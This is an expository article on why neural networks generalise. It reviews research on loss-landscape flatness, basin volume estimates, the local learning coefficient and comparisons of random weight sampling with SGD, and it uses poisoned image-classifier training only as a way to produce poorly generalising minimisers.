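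In 2017, Wu and colleagues computed the Hessian eigenvalues of an MNIST network with 3,781 weights, both at good minimisers and at bad ones obtained with attack sets. Most eigenvalues were close to zero, and a few were negative because training had stopped before reaching a strict minimum. The largest eigenvalues were much larger at the bad minimisers. They then summed the logarithms of the largest eigenvalues, which amounts to applying the ellipsoid formula to only the steepest directions. Across dozens of small networks, a larger sum went with lower test accuracy. They found the same pattern in a ResNet with half a million weights, using the Hessian's Frobenius norm, estimated from 100 random vectors.

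The sum could hardly distinguish minimisers with similar test accuracy. It is also only a proxy for the basin of attraction that Wu and colleagues wanted to measure, which can extend far beyond the region where local curvature describes the loss.

They supported the measurements with a bound for two-layer networks of the form f(x) = Σ aₖ·σ(bₖ·x + cₖ), where σ is the function that each hidden unit applies:

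2·E‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ ‖H_c‖² + ‖B‖⁴ + 2CD√R + sampling error.

The left side measures complexity by how quickly the output changes with the input. On the right, H_c is the part of the Hessian for the biases cₖ, B contains the input weights bₖ, and R is the training loss. C is the largest second derivative of σ, which Wu and colleagues take as zero for ReLU units, and D is the largest value of |aₖ|·‖bₖ‖². If the input weights are small and the network fits its training data, a flat minimiser must therefore compute a slowly varying function.

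Wu and colleagues also concluded that simple functions lie in flat regions, but this converse does not follow from the bound. The condition on the input weights also matters, because multiplying bₖ and cₖ by t and dividing aₖ by t leaves the function unchanged. At a perfect fit, this rescaling multiplies ‖B‖⁴ by t⁴ and divides ‖H_c‖² by t⁴, so it can shrink either term only by enlarging the other.

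### Volume from random directions

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* estimated the volume of the cutoff basin directly, without assuming a bowl:

1. Draw a random direction φ of length 1 in weight space.
2. Move along it from the minimiser until the training loss reaches 0.1, and record the distance r(φ).
3. Do this for 3,000 directions and average r(φ)ⁿ, where n is the number of weights.
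4. Multiply by ωₙ = πⁿᐟ²/Γ(1 + n/2), the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. Γ is a function that extends the factorial to fractions.

Suppose a two-dimensional basin is an ellipse that extends 2 units from its centre along one axis and 1 unit along the other. At 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° to the long axis, the squared distances from the centre to the edge are 4, 1.6, 1 and 1.6. Multiplying their average, 2.05, by π gives an estimated area of 6.44, compared with the true area of 6.28.

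In a network, the exponent n is so large that small differences in width produce enormous differences in volume. The paper's CIFAR-10 ResNet has 269,722 weights. A basin 10% narrower in every dimension has 0.9²⁶⁹⁷²² times the volume, which is about 12,300 orders of magnitude smaller. If it is only 1% narrower, its volume is still about 1,180 orders of magnitude smaller.

On the SVHN house-number dataset, the paper varied the share of poison examples to obtain minimisers with a range of test accuracies. The less accurate minimisers had shorter distances to the cutoff, and the basins of the good minimisers were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those of the bad ones. If that network also had 269,722 weights, a difference in basin width of about 8% would produce this gap. The paper concluded that an optimiser would almost never find a bad minimiser by chance.

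That conclusion needs two further assumptions. The measurement compares individual basins, but the chance of hitting a bad one depends on the total volume of all bad basins. Training must also enter low-loss regions roughly in proportion to their volume. Scherlis and Belrose separate these factors for two low-loss regions A and B:

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [μ(A)/μ(B)] + log [d(A)/d(B)].

Here P is the probability that training ends in a region, μ is the probability that random initial weights already lie in it, and d is the average factor by which training increases the probability density there. Volume measurements concern only the first term on the right.

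### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network (multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by it) can change its sharpness without changing its function. An example is the network w2·ReLU(w1·x), trained with squared loss on the input 1 with target 1. For positive w1 the loss is (w1·w2 − 1)², and the eigenvalues of the Hessian at a minimiser are 0 and 2(w1² + w2²). The larger eigenvalue is 4 at (w1, w2) = (1, 1) and 200.02 at (10, 0.1), although both networks give the same output for every input.

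For networks with one hidden layer, Dinh and colleagues proved that this affects several measures of flatness:

- Rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue and the trace as large as one likes.
- It can also make the highest loss within a fixed distance ε of the minimiser large. If one shrinks the first layer until its norm is ε, setting that whole layer to zero is within reach, and the network then gives a constant output.
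- The connected region below a loss cutoff has infinite volume around every minimiser whose layers are both non-zero, because the region follows the rescaled solutions without end.

A sharp minimiser can therefore generalise as well as a flat one. Flatness may still correlate with generalisation among trained networks, because training doesn't choose layer scales arbitrarily. In the example, rescaling can raise the larger eigenvalue without limit but can't lower it below 4. Dinh and colleagues also consider more general changes of variables, which can make chosen minimisers flatter as well as sharper.

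Wu and colleagues replied that training starts, and usually ends, at small weights, so the Hessian term dominates their bound. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* used filter normalisation instead.

Fan and colleagues noted that volume may be more robust than eigenvalues, and calculated that rescaling leaves the straight-line basin volume unchanged in a model with two weights. They were unsure whether this holds in higher dimensions. The argument of Dinh and colleagues shows that it holds only if rescaling multiplies and divides equal numbers of parameters. Multiplying n₁ parameters by α and dividing n₂ by α maps straight lines to straight lines and multiplies volumes by α^(n₁ − n₂). In Fan and colleagues' main MNIST network, doubling the 200,960 weights and biases of the first layer and halving the 32,768 weights of the second would enlarge the raw volume by about 50,600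 orders of magnitude. Filter normalisation avoids this problem. They used it in most of their experiments, and found the same trends on MNIST without it.

A measure that rescaling doesn't change may still predict generalisation poorly. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which proposes one such measure, notes that measures with this property differ in how closely they track generalisation.

### Why random directions underestimate volume

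Scherlis and Belrose found a separate problem with the volume estimate. The estimate is correct when averaged over infinitely many directions, but with a realistic number of directions it is almost always far too small, often by millions of orders of magnitude. This is because most of the average comes from a few rare directions that extend a long way through flat parts of the basin.

Suppose a basin is an ellipsoid that extends a distance of 1 along half of its principal directions and 10 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball whose radius is the geometric mean, √10 ≈ 3.16. But a random direction mixes all the principal directions, and the steep ones make it reach the edge sooner. In high dimensions, the distance r to the edge is almost always close to 1.41, the solution of 1/r² = ½(1/1² + 1/10²). With a million weights, using this distance as the radius makes the volume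 estimate too small by about 352,000 orders of magnitude, and sampling a few thousand more directions would barely reduce the error.

The error can also reverse a comparison. A round basin of radius 1.5 is far smaller than this ellipsoid but would look larger, because it extends 1.5 in random directions and the ellipsoid extends only 1.41. Even a large measured gap is therefore reliable only if the two basins have similarly varied widths or the gap exceeds the difference between their errors.

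To reduce the error, Scherlis and Belrose sample flat directions more often and correct for the uneven sampling. They multiply a uniformly random direction u by a matrix P that stretches it towards flat directions, measure the distance r to the cutoff along v = Pu, and average rⁿ/‖v‖ⁿ instead of rⁿ. P must have determinant 1 so that it preserves volume. For an exact ellipsoid, a P proportional to H^(−1/2) would make every sample give the exact volume. In large networks, they construct P from the running averages of squared gradients that the optimiser Adam stores for each weight.

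The researchers can tell whether a choice of P helps because the estimate is very unlikely to be too high. The probability that it exceeds the true volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10ᵐ, so a larger estimate is almost certainly closer to the truth. They were surprised that the diagonal of the Hessian worked much better than the full matrix on a small network with 4,810 weights. They don't know how far even the improved estimates are from the true volumes.

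Some weights have no effect, such as those attached to pixels that are blank in every image, and these make the ordinary volume infinite. Scherlis and Belrose therefore calculate the probability, which is always finite, that random initial weights fall in the region. They also changed the region itself, which contains networks whose outputs have an average KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) below 0.01 from those of the trained network. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the probability is roughly 1 in 10^360,000,000.

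### The poisoned ConvNeXt

Scherlis and Belrose applied this method to two copies of ConvNeXt, an image network with 3.4 million weights, one trained normally on CIFAR-10 and the other with poison examples. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, with or without the correction. The difference appeared both on held-out images and on the clean training images, where the two networks behave almost identically, so detecting it did not require any of the poison examples.

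For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order reversed around 30,000 steps, when the losses on the validation and poison sets also began to diverge strongly. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that poisoning at first only slows learning, and that a network that has learned less occupies a larger volume. Later, the poisoned network has to store exceptions and its volume falls below that of the normal one.

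Basin volume also fell smoothly during the training of Pythia 31M. A smaller volume can therefore mean either that a network has learned more or that it has memorised more. Comparing the volumes of two networks is informative about generalisation only when both fit the training data about equally well.

### Minimisers from more data

Fan and colleagues compared networks that meet this condition but were trained on different amounts of data. They measured straight-line volumes with 500 filter-normalised directions and a cutoff of 0.1, or 0.01 for modular arithmetic, where losses are much smaller. They didn't use the correction for flat directions, but argued that the differences between minimisers were larger than the errors. The trends were the same with lower cutoffs and with only 50 directions, although neither check removes the bias of random directions.

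The poisoned minimisers came from training on 6,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, plus wrongly labelled images. Their basins in the loss on the original images were smaller than those of normal minimisers, except in a few CIFAR-10 runs that added only a small number of wrongly labelled images.

They then added correctly labelled images instead. On the loss of the small dataset, the minimisers trained on more data again had smaller basins, but this time they generalised much better. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected network reached 19.7% test accuracy when trained on 0.1% of the data and 52.8% when trained on all of it. At every dataset size they tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the minimiser trained on a given dataset had a larger basin on that dataset's loss than any minimiser trained on more data. On the loss of 60 MNIST images, the network trained on all 60,000 also had shorter distances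 to the cutoff by most measures, including the mean, minimum and maximum.

The volume hypothesis claims that training finds generalising solutions mainly because they fill far more of weight space than bad ones. These results support one part of it, that training favours large volumes, but contradict the other part, that the largest regions hold the solutions that generalise best. For the small dataset, the best solutions known occupied regions too small for training to find.

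Most sharp minimisers seem to generalise poorly, so searching for small basins would not solve the problem of finding minimisers that generalise well. Adding wrongly labelled images to the training data shrank the basin volume more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones.

On the image datasets, the volume around the minimiser that training found fell predictably as the dataset grew. Fan and colleagues describe the trend by r_max ∝ D^α, where r_max is the longest distance to the cutoff in any sampled direction and D is the number of training examples. This relation held as D increased a thousandfold. The table gives α and the factor by which r_max changes when D increases tenfold.

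| Data and network | α | Change in r_max for ten times more data | Test accuracy with 0.1% of the data | Test accuracy with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.18 | × 0.66 | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | × 0.82 | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | −0.37 | × 0.42 | 63.9% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.34 | × 0.46 | 19.7% | 52.8% |
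| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.23 | × 0.58 | 23.0% | 75.5% |

On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the convolutional network was more accurate and its basins shrank less. Fan and colleagues suggest that a well-suited architecture makes the loss on a small dataset more like the loss on all possible data, so new examples change it less. The exponent also depends on how it is measured. For the fully connected MNIST network, lowering the cutoff to 0.01 changed it from −0.18 to −0.26, and removing filter normalisation changed it to −0.09. So the power law may describe a real regularity, but its exponent depends on more than the dataset.

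The pattern did not hold on two tasks, the swiss roll and modular arithmetic (adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 97). On larger datasets, the minimiser that training found sometimes had a smaller basin than minimisers trained on even more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be enough minimisers with smaller basins to fill more space together, but they didn't count them. The differences were about as large as those between random seeds, and on the swiss roll the choice of cutoff could change which basin looked larger, so these cases are weak evidence either way.

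Networks trained on modular arithmetic also show grokking, a sudden improvement on held-out data long after they have fitted their training data. Fan and colleagues trained on about a third of the possible sums and extended training from 500 to 5,000 epochs. The training loss barely changed, but test accuracy rose greatly. The basin volume shrank steadily, even during the long period when test accuracy was flat. The sharper solution therefore generalised better, even though the training data were the same throughout. On MNIST, extending training changed the volume and the test accuracy very little.

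### The local learning coefficient

Basin volume depends on the chosen loss cutoff. The local learning coefficient (LLC) instead describes how quickly the volume shrinks as the cutoff approaches the minimum. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, define it through the volume V(ε) of the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

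V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m − 1),

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a whole number. For the loss w1² + w2², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only w1² and w2 can vary freely between 0 and 1, the area is 2√ε and λ is ½. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, and flat directions lower it. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects a lower value with a model that one can compress further.

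Rescaling a weight changes c but not λ. The loss w² gives a width of 2√ε and the loss 100w² gives a width of 0.2√ε, but λ is ½ for both. The rescaling objection therefore doesn't apply to the LLC, but the LLC also doesn't measure ordinary differences in width. In the two-weight linear model and the sine model introduced at the start, every solution has an LLC of ½, so the LLC can't distinguish the good solutions from the bad ones.

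The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which concerns Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to all weight settings and updates them using the data. With n training examples, the probability of the region around a solution with training loss L and LLC λ is roughly proportional to exp(−nL)·n^(−λ). If two solutions have equal training loss and their LLCs differ by 50, the region around the one with the lower LLC is about 10²⁰⁰ times as probable when n is 10,000. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on generalisation error that is smaller near global minimisers with a smaller LLC, although a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

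Gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects. The theory also defines the LLC using the loss over all possible examples, which a memorising solution doesn't minimise. In practice, researchers estimate the LLC from training data by taking noisy gradient steps near the trained weights and measuring how far the average loss rises. Halfway through training, the weights may not be at a minimum. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) proposes an estimate that uses the variance of the loss, so it doesn't need the loss at the minimum as a reference.

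Cullen and colleagues tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) during grokking in a two-layer network that learned addition modulo 53, averaging over 100 random seeds. The estimated LLC rose and then fell as validation accuracy improved, while training accuracy hardly changed. The trace of the Hessian also rose and fell, but after both accuracies levelled off it rose again while the LLC kept falling. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as a move from a memorising solution with a high LLC to a generalising one with a lower LLC.

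Their formulas support this reading less than their measurements do. With 1,024 hidden units, the formula for memorising gives an LLC of at most 27,136, while the formula for a typical generalising solution gives 80,896. The two values aren't directly comparable because the first assumes that the hidden layer is frozen. The generalising value would fall below 27,136 only if the trained network effectively used no more than 343 distinct hidden units. Cullen and colleagues do say that the generalising formula gives a reference value and that trained networks may have a lower LLC.

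A falling LLC can be consistent with the shrinking volume that Fan and colleagues measured. Suppose that, at a cutoff of ε, the memorising basin has volume ε¹⁰⁰ and the generalising basin has volume 10⁻²⁰⁰·ε⁵⁰. The generalising basin has the lower LLC, but at a cutoff of 0.01 it is smaller by 100 orders of magnitude. It is larger only at cutoffs below 0.0001. The experiments also used different networks and moduli, so this is only one possible explanation.

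LLCs are hard to compare across architectures. In the experiments of Cullen and colleagues, wider networks ended with higher LLCs, even though networks of every width eventually generalised. Lakkapragada (2025) briefly reports a case where a wide network that memorised a wave-shaped function had a smaller LLC than a linear model that generalised (*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*).

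Lakkapragada also estimated the LLC of polynomial models and obtained values below the theoretical one, which is half the number of coefficients. He attributes this to different polynomials agreeing on the limited range of inputs, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. A more likely reason is that high powers of numbers between −1 and 1 are close to zero, so their coefficients barely affect the loss and add little to the estimate.

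### Which comparisons flatness gets right

When the dataset stays the same and only the optimiser changes, flatter solutions often generalise better. Fan and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the worst loss within a small radius of the current weights, led to larger basins and modestly better test accuracy than AdamW. Training with smaller batches on MNIST had the same effects. But among 50 networks that differed only in their initial weights, the relation between basin volume and test accuracy was noisy and depended on the task and the amount of data.

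Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, obtained different results with larger image networks and measures designed to be robust to layer rescaling. Networks trained with weight decay, data augmentation or SAM were often sharper than those trained without them, yet they generalised better. Among the unregularised networks, flatter ones tended to have a smaller gap between training and test performance, but this did not hold among networks trained with both augmentation and SAM. Part of the difference may come from the cross-entropy loss, because a network that fits its training set with very high confidence has tiny gradients and therefore looks flat on a measure built from them. Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained networks on artificial two-class problems and found that moving the classes closer together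 could make the solutions sharper even when they generalised perfectly.

| Comparison | Flatter solution | Solution that generalises better |
|---|---|---|
| Normal or poisoned training | Normal | Normal |
| Small or large batches, by volume | Small batches | Small batches |
| SAM or AdamW, by volume | SAM | SAM |
| With or without regularisation, by measures designed to withstand rescaling | Often without | With |
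| Little or much correct data, on the small dataset's loss | Little data | Much data |
| Before or after grokking, by volume | Before | After |

Flatness is most reliable for separating ordinary solutions from poisoned ones, and fairly reliable when solutions differ only in the optimiser used. It fails when the better solution comes from more data or from learning a more exact rule. The small basin volume of poisoned solutions may therefore help explain why training avoids them, but a large basin volume does not show that a network has found the best solution its training data allow.

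## Finding solutions without gradient descent

Volume measurements around trained networks compare individual basins, whereas random sampling draws from all basins at once. If basin volume determines where training ends, randomly sampled weights that fit the training data should generalise about as well as trained ones.

Fan and colleagues give nearly the same version of the volume hypothesis, in which gradient descent and random sampling should be similarly likely to produce a minimiser with a given test loss. They accept that gradient descent has other biases that favour generalisation, so volume would have to explain much, but not all, of the effect.

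### Guess and Check

Guess and Check is the simplest way to run this test. It draws every weight at random from a fixed distribution, called the prior, and accepts the network if it classifies every training example correctly. Otherwise, it discards all the weights and draws again. The accepted networks are a random sample from the prior, conditioned on fitting the data. With a uniform prior, every setting that fits is equally likely, so if 90% of the volume of weight settings that fit the data generalises well, about 90% of the accepted networks will too.

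Guess and Check can give a different result from gradient descent in the two-weight linear model, whose minimisers lie on the line w1 + w2 = 2. Suppose the prior for each weight is uniform between −5 and 5, and the method accepts any draw that fits the training data very closely. The accepted values of w1 then spread evenly from −3 to 5. If the true rule is x1 + x2, the right value is 1, and the average squared error on the input (1, 0) is about 5.3. Gradient descent from zero reaches (1, 1) and makes no error. With a prior between 0 and 2, the average squared error of Guess and Check would be only 0.33, so its result depends on the prior as well as the model.

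Drawing random networks until one fits the training set is extremely slow. A random function labels n two-class examples correctly with probability 1/2ⁿ. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) uses this baseline. At this rate, one success takes about 65,000 draws with 16 examples and 4.3 billion with 32. With 64 examples, a computer that checks a million networks per second would need about 585,000 years. With ten classes, even 30 examples would take around 10³⁰ draws. These counts are only rough for real networks. For example, many random networks give nearly every input the same label, which makes them less likely than a random function to fit a small training set with two classes.

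### Comparisons with SGD on a few images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues reported in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) that Guess and Check and other gradient-free methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's when training data were scarce. They concluded that generalisation doesn't depend strongly on the choice of optimiser.

Chiang and colleagues tested Guess and Check on telling apart two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, with 2 to 32 training images. They used a LeNet, an early convolutional image network, with more than 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The network was large enough to fit the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images, so bad minimisers existed. In a talk about the work, they described Guess and Check as very similar to SGD and much better than linear models. Wider networks also did better.

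Scaling up a network's weights can lower its cross-entropy loss without changing any of its answers, so Chiang and colleagues normalised the weights of each layer before computing the loss. They then sorted the networks into bins by this normalised loss and compared SGD with Guess and Check within each bin. They acknowledged that SGD would do much better without the bins, because most of the networks that Guess and Check finds have higher losses.

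This weakens the support for the volume hypothesis. If SGD usually ends in a bin that random drawing rarely reaches, then reaching that bin is part of SGD's effect, and comparing only networks within the same bin removes that part from the results.

For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used two searches that don't follow the gradient. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, and Random Greedy Search tries random points near the best solution so far, looking for an improvement. Both generalised about as well as SGD. This is evidence that networks don't need gradients to generalise, but both searches improve a solution step by step, so they don't sample the fitting volume evenly. Chiang and colleagues accepted that these results don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

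Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison between SGD and Guess and Check, and traced much of the similarity in their results to SGD's starting weights. They produced 2,000 LeNets that fitted 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess and Check. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and Check's accuracy hardly changed, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network does not change its classifications.

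Large starting weights hinder SGD because they produce large outputs. For two classes, the loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the score of the right class minus that of the wrong one. The slope of this loss with respect to z has size 1/(1 + e^z), which is 0.27 at z = 1 but only 0.000045 at z = 10. A network with large outputs therefore almost stops learning once it classifies every training example correctly, even if the boundary between the classes runs close to some of them. Peleg and Hein describe the earlier comparison as one between random networks and an SGD run that stops too early.

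They also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These already fitted the training images, but further training improved test accuracy in almost every case, and the final networks were much like those SGD reaches from an ordinary start. Training can continue because cross-entropy, unlike squared loss, still has a gradient after every label is right. Random drawing rarely finds the better networks, so they must take up little of the fitting volume. At least on this task, SGD does more than pick solutions in proportion to their volume.

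### Wider and deeper networks

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of three kinds of network, using up to 32 MNIST images or 24 CIFAR-10 images. For each training set, they collected 100 networks that fit it using SGD and 100 using Guess and Check, and they repeated this with four different sets of images. They used no augmentation or weight decay. They attributed an effect of size to the architecture if it was similar for both methods, and to the optimiser if it appeared only with SGD.

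As the networks got wider, SGD became more accurate while Guess and Check stayed about the same, apart from a slight early improvement for LeNet on CIFAR-10. The probability that a random network fits the data also stayed constant. So in these experiments the advantage of width came from SGD, which found decision boundaries further from the training images in wider networks. The many extra weights didn't make random solutions worse.

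This contradicts what Chiang and colleagues found, because the two groups normalise the loss differently. Chiang and colleagues divided a network's output by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. But a layer's Frobenius norm can grow with its width even if the layer stretches its input no more than before. For example, the identity matrix with 100 rows leaves every input unchanged but has a Frobenius norm of 10. Across five such layers, the product is 100,000. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the output that they measured on the training and test images. Among random networks with similar losses under this normalisation, accuracy fell with width instead of rising. Because the choice of normalisation can reverse the result, Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy.

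Adding layers made Guess and Check less accurate, while SGD's accuracy fell or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, at least for such small training sets. Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training data by chance, which Peleg and Hein take as a sign that these networks compute more complex functions. Another possible reason is that random deep networks more often give all images the same label, and so fail to fit both classes.

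When trained with SGD on 400 images, the narrowest LeNet fitted them all and generalised much better than when it was trained on only a few. So even this network has settings that fit a small dataset and generalise well, but neither SGD nor random sampling usually finds them when given only a few images. Fan and colleagues' small-data runs on MNIST also missed better solutions.

### Random networks are not random functions

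Guess and Check does far better than chance, even when SGD outperforms it. With 16 MNIST images, it reached about 83% accuracy on a task where chance is 50%, so random networks must already be biased towards functions that suit the data. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of this bias in untrained networks.

They drew random weights, computed the network's output on a regular grid of inputs, and measured how complex the resulting function was. One measure splits the function into waves and takes the average frequency:

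C = Σ k·f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k),

where k is a frequency and f̃(k) is the size of the wave at that frequency. If a function has a wave of size 4 at frequency 1 and one of size 1 at frequency 6, its complexity is (4 + 6)/5 = 2. The other measures used polynomials instead of waves, or the size of a compressed list of the outputs. All of them agreed closely.

Almost every random ReLU network computed a simple function, and making the weights larger or adding layers hardly changed this. Such networks can also represent complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights, which random sampling almost never produces. Width had no effect on complexity, which is consistent with the accuracy of Guess and Check staying about the same as networks got wider.

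With tanh or sine units, by contrast, random functions became much more complex as the weights grew or the network got deeper. Multiplying internal signals together also raised complexity. Shortcut connections lowered it, and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a layer, made it independent of the size of the weights. Teney and colleagues also built a network whose random functions had equal amounts of every frequency, so its outputs looked like noise. Gradient descent could train this network, but they found it practically useless because it was not biased towards any level of complexity.

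These results shift the explanation from the loss landscape to the parameterisation, which is how weights determine a function. The same function can take up a large part of weight space in one architecture and a tiny part in another, regardless of the training set or loss. Teney and colleagues cite Chiang and colleagues' Guess and Check result as one reason to doubt that gradient descent is necessary. Peleg and Hein's comparison weakens that evidence, but it doesn't affect the measurements on untrained networks.

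Teney and colleagues found that on tasks such as modular arithmetic, architectures biased towards more complex functions could generalise better than those biased towards simple ones. They also found that matching the complexity of the functions an architecture favours to that of the task is rarely enough, because two architectures can favour quite different functions of the same complexity.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) argues that the volume hypothesis follows from the preference for simplicity. Whether a solution generalises depends on the true rule, so its volume alone can't explain why it is a good one. This is a fair objection to volume as a final explanation, but it leaves open how much gradient descent contributes to selecting solutions that generalise, beyond the effect of volume.

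### Why a large share of the fits can be good

A short calculation shows how random fits can generalise in a network with far more weights than examples. Suppose that a random network computes the true function with probability p. Any network that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of all inputs fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Averaged over training sets, the share of bad networks among those that fit is therefore at most

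(1 − ε)ⁿ / p.

With p = 1/2¹⁰⁰, ε = 5% and n = 1,500, this is about 1 in 2,000. So even if the true function is extremely rare among random networks, it can dominate among those that fit a large enough training set. The number of examples needed grows with log(1/p), regardless of the number of weights.

Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) used reasoning of this kind in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* for networks whose weights take only a limited set of values. Madhow and Wang (2026) explain in *Deep lifts* that a small network that computes the true function has a vast number of equivalents inside a larger one. Suppose the small network has w units per layer and the large one has W units in each of D layers. We can place the small network inside the large one by fixing only the weights that lead into w units of each layer. Some of these weights copy the small network, and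 the others are set to zero so that the remaining units can't interfere. This fixes about w·W weights per layer and leaves the rest free.

If each weight can take q values, the probability p is then at least about q^(−wWD). The number of examples needed is proportional to w·W·D·log q, while the number of weights is roughly W²·D. When the network is very wide and the true function is simple, the number of examples needed is therefore much smaller than the number of weights.

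This counting fails for ordinary continuous weights, because the probability of drawing exactly zero is itself zero. Madhow and Wang solve the problem by letting every weight vary slightly around its intended value and showing that the small network still computes nearly the same function. Their theorem covers ReLU networks whose weights are uniform between −M and M, conditioned on fitting every training target to within τ. If a network of width w and depth d matches the true function to within τ/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ the share of new inputs with an error above τ is less than

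(C₀·w·W·D·log q_eff + log(1/δ)) / n.

Here C₀ depends on the number of inputs and outputs, and q_eff replaces the number of values per weight. For a general small network, log q_eff grows in proportion to the network's depth, because small changes in the weights can add up from layer to layer.

Suppose a network with 5 units in each of 2 layers can compute the true function, and the large network has 10,000 units in each of 3 layers. With 10 inputs between −1 and 1, one output, weights between −1 and 1 and a precision of 0.01, the upper bound on log q_eff is about 50. Even if C₀ were 1, the theorem would need more than 7.5 million examples to guarantee anything. That is far fewer than the large network's 200 million weights, but most networks train on much less data relative to their size. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for any actual test accuracy.

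Madhow and Wang also allow m of the labels to be wrong. The bound becomes proportional to W·(wD + m)·d/n, apart from logarithmic factors. Random solutions can therefore fit some false labels and still be right on most new inputs. If a constant share of the labels is wrong, more data doesn't bring the bound to zero. For a deep enough network, it levels off near W times that share. With 1,000 units per layer and 1% wrong labels, this would be about 10, which is useless as a bound because an error rate can't exceed 1.

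### Matrix factorisation

Madhow and Wang's theorem gives an upper limit on error, so it can't show that random sampling is worse than gradient descent. Alexander and colleagues proved that it can be worse for matrix factorisation, a simplified network whose weight matrices are multiplied to give one matrix, W_L···W_2·W_1. The task is to match an unknown target matrix. The training data are weighted sums of the target's entries, and the test is whether the product also agrees with the target on other such sums. The depth is the number of matrices, and the width is the size of the dimensions between them. Their analysis covers both linear models and models with a nonlinear function between the matrices.

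They proved that Guess and Check generalises worse as the width grows, until it does no better than drawing the weights once without looking at the training data. To their knowledge, this is the first case in which Guess and Check is provably worse than gradient descent. But they also proved that Guess and Check generalises better as the depth grows, and perfectly in the limit. Their experiments showed the same contrast.

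A small linear example makes both results plausible. Suppose the target is a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the training data are its first three entries, 1, 2 and 2. The learner has to predict the missing 4.

The product of two random matrices with k units between them shows the effect of width. Each entry is a sum of k independent terms with mean zero. If the weights are scaled to keep the spread of the entries fixed, the four entries approach independent normal variables as k grows. In this limit, keeping only the products whose first three entries are 1, 2 and 2 gives no information about the fourth, which has the same distribution around zero as it would without any training data.

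When the product contains many matrices, its entries are closely related. Each random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and after many multiplications one direction dominates. The product then has nearly rank one, so its rows are nearly multiples of a single row. If the first row is (1, 2) and the second starts with 2, the second row must be close to (2, 4). Almost every deep product that fits the three known entries therefore predicts the missing one correctly.

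Depth helps here because deep random products favour rank-one matrices, and the target has rank one. If the missing entry were 0, the target would have rank two, but a deep random product would still predict about 4. For depth to help, the training data must also identify the target among rank-one matrices.

The width result is compatible with the theorems on small networks inside large ones. Alexander and colleagues keep the amount of data, n, fixed while the width goes to infinity, and with fixed n the bound of Madhow and Wang grows with W until it guarantees nothing.

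Peleg and Hein's experiments are harder to reconcile with either theorem, since width made no difference to random image networks and depth made them worse. Width may have made no difference partly because a wide random ReLU network still gives similar outputs for similar images. The label of one image therefore gives information about the labels of similar images, whereas separate entries of a wide linear product become unrelated. As for depth, there is no reason to expect a linear model's preference for rank-one matrices to carry over to classifying digits.

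### Larger training sets

Researchers can't run Guess and Check on training sets of ordinary size, so they have tried to calculate or estimate what it would find. In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, Mingard and colleagues (2021) treated SGD as an approximate Bayesian sampler. A Bayesian sampler draws weight settings in proportion to their probability given the training data. If it rules out every setting that makes a training error and treats the rest alike, it draws from the same distribution as Guess and Check. Mingard and colleagues argued that SGD reaches each function with roughly the same probability as such a sampler would, so most of the preference for good solutions would come from the architecture.

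One can calculate those probabilities for realistic datasets by approximating the network as infinitely wide, because the outputs of a random network then follow a normal distribution. Peleg and Hein object that this approximation doesn't apply to practical networks. Their results strengthen the objection, since SGD improved with width but random sampling did not. But their training sets had at most 32 images, and the two methods could become more alike with more data.

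Pakman and colleagues tested this with up to 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST and all ten classes. Their networks' weights could only be 1 or −1, so the volume of a set of solutions is the number of weight settings in it. The smallest network had 75,958 weights and therefore 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings.

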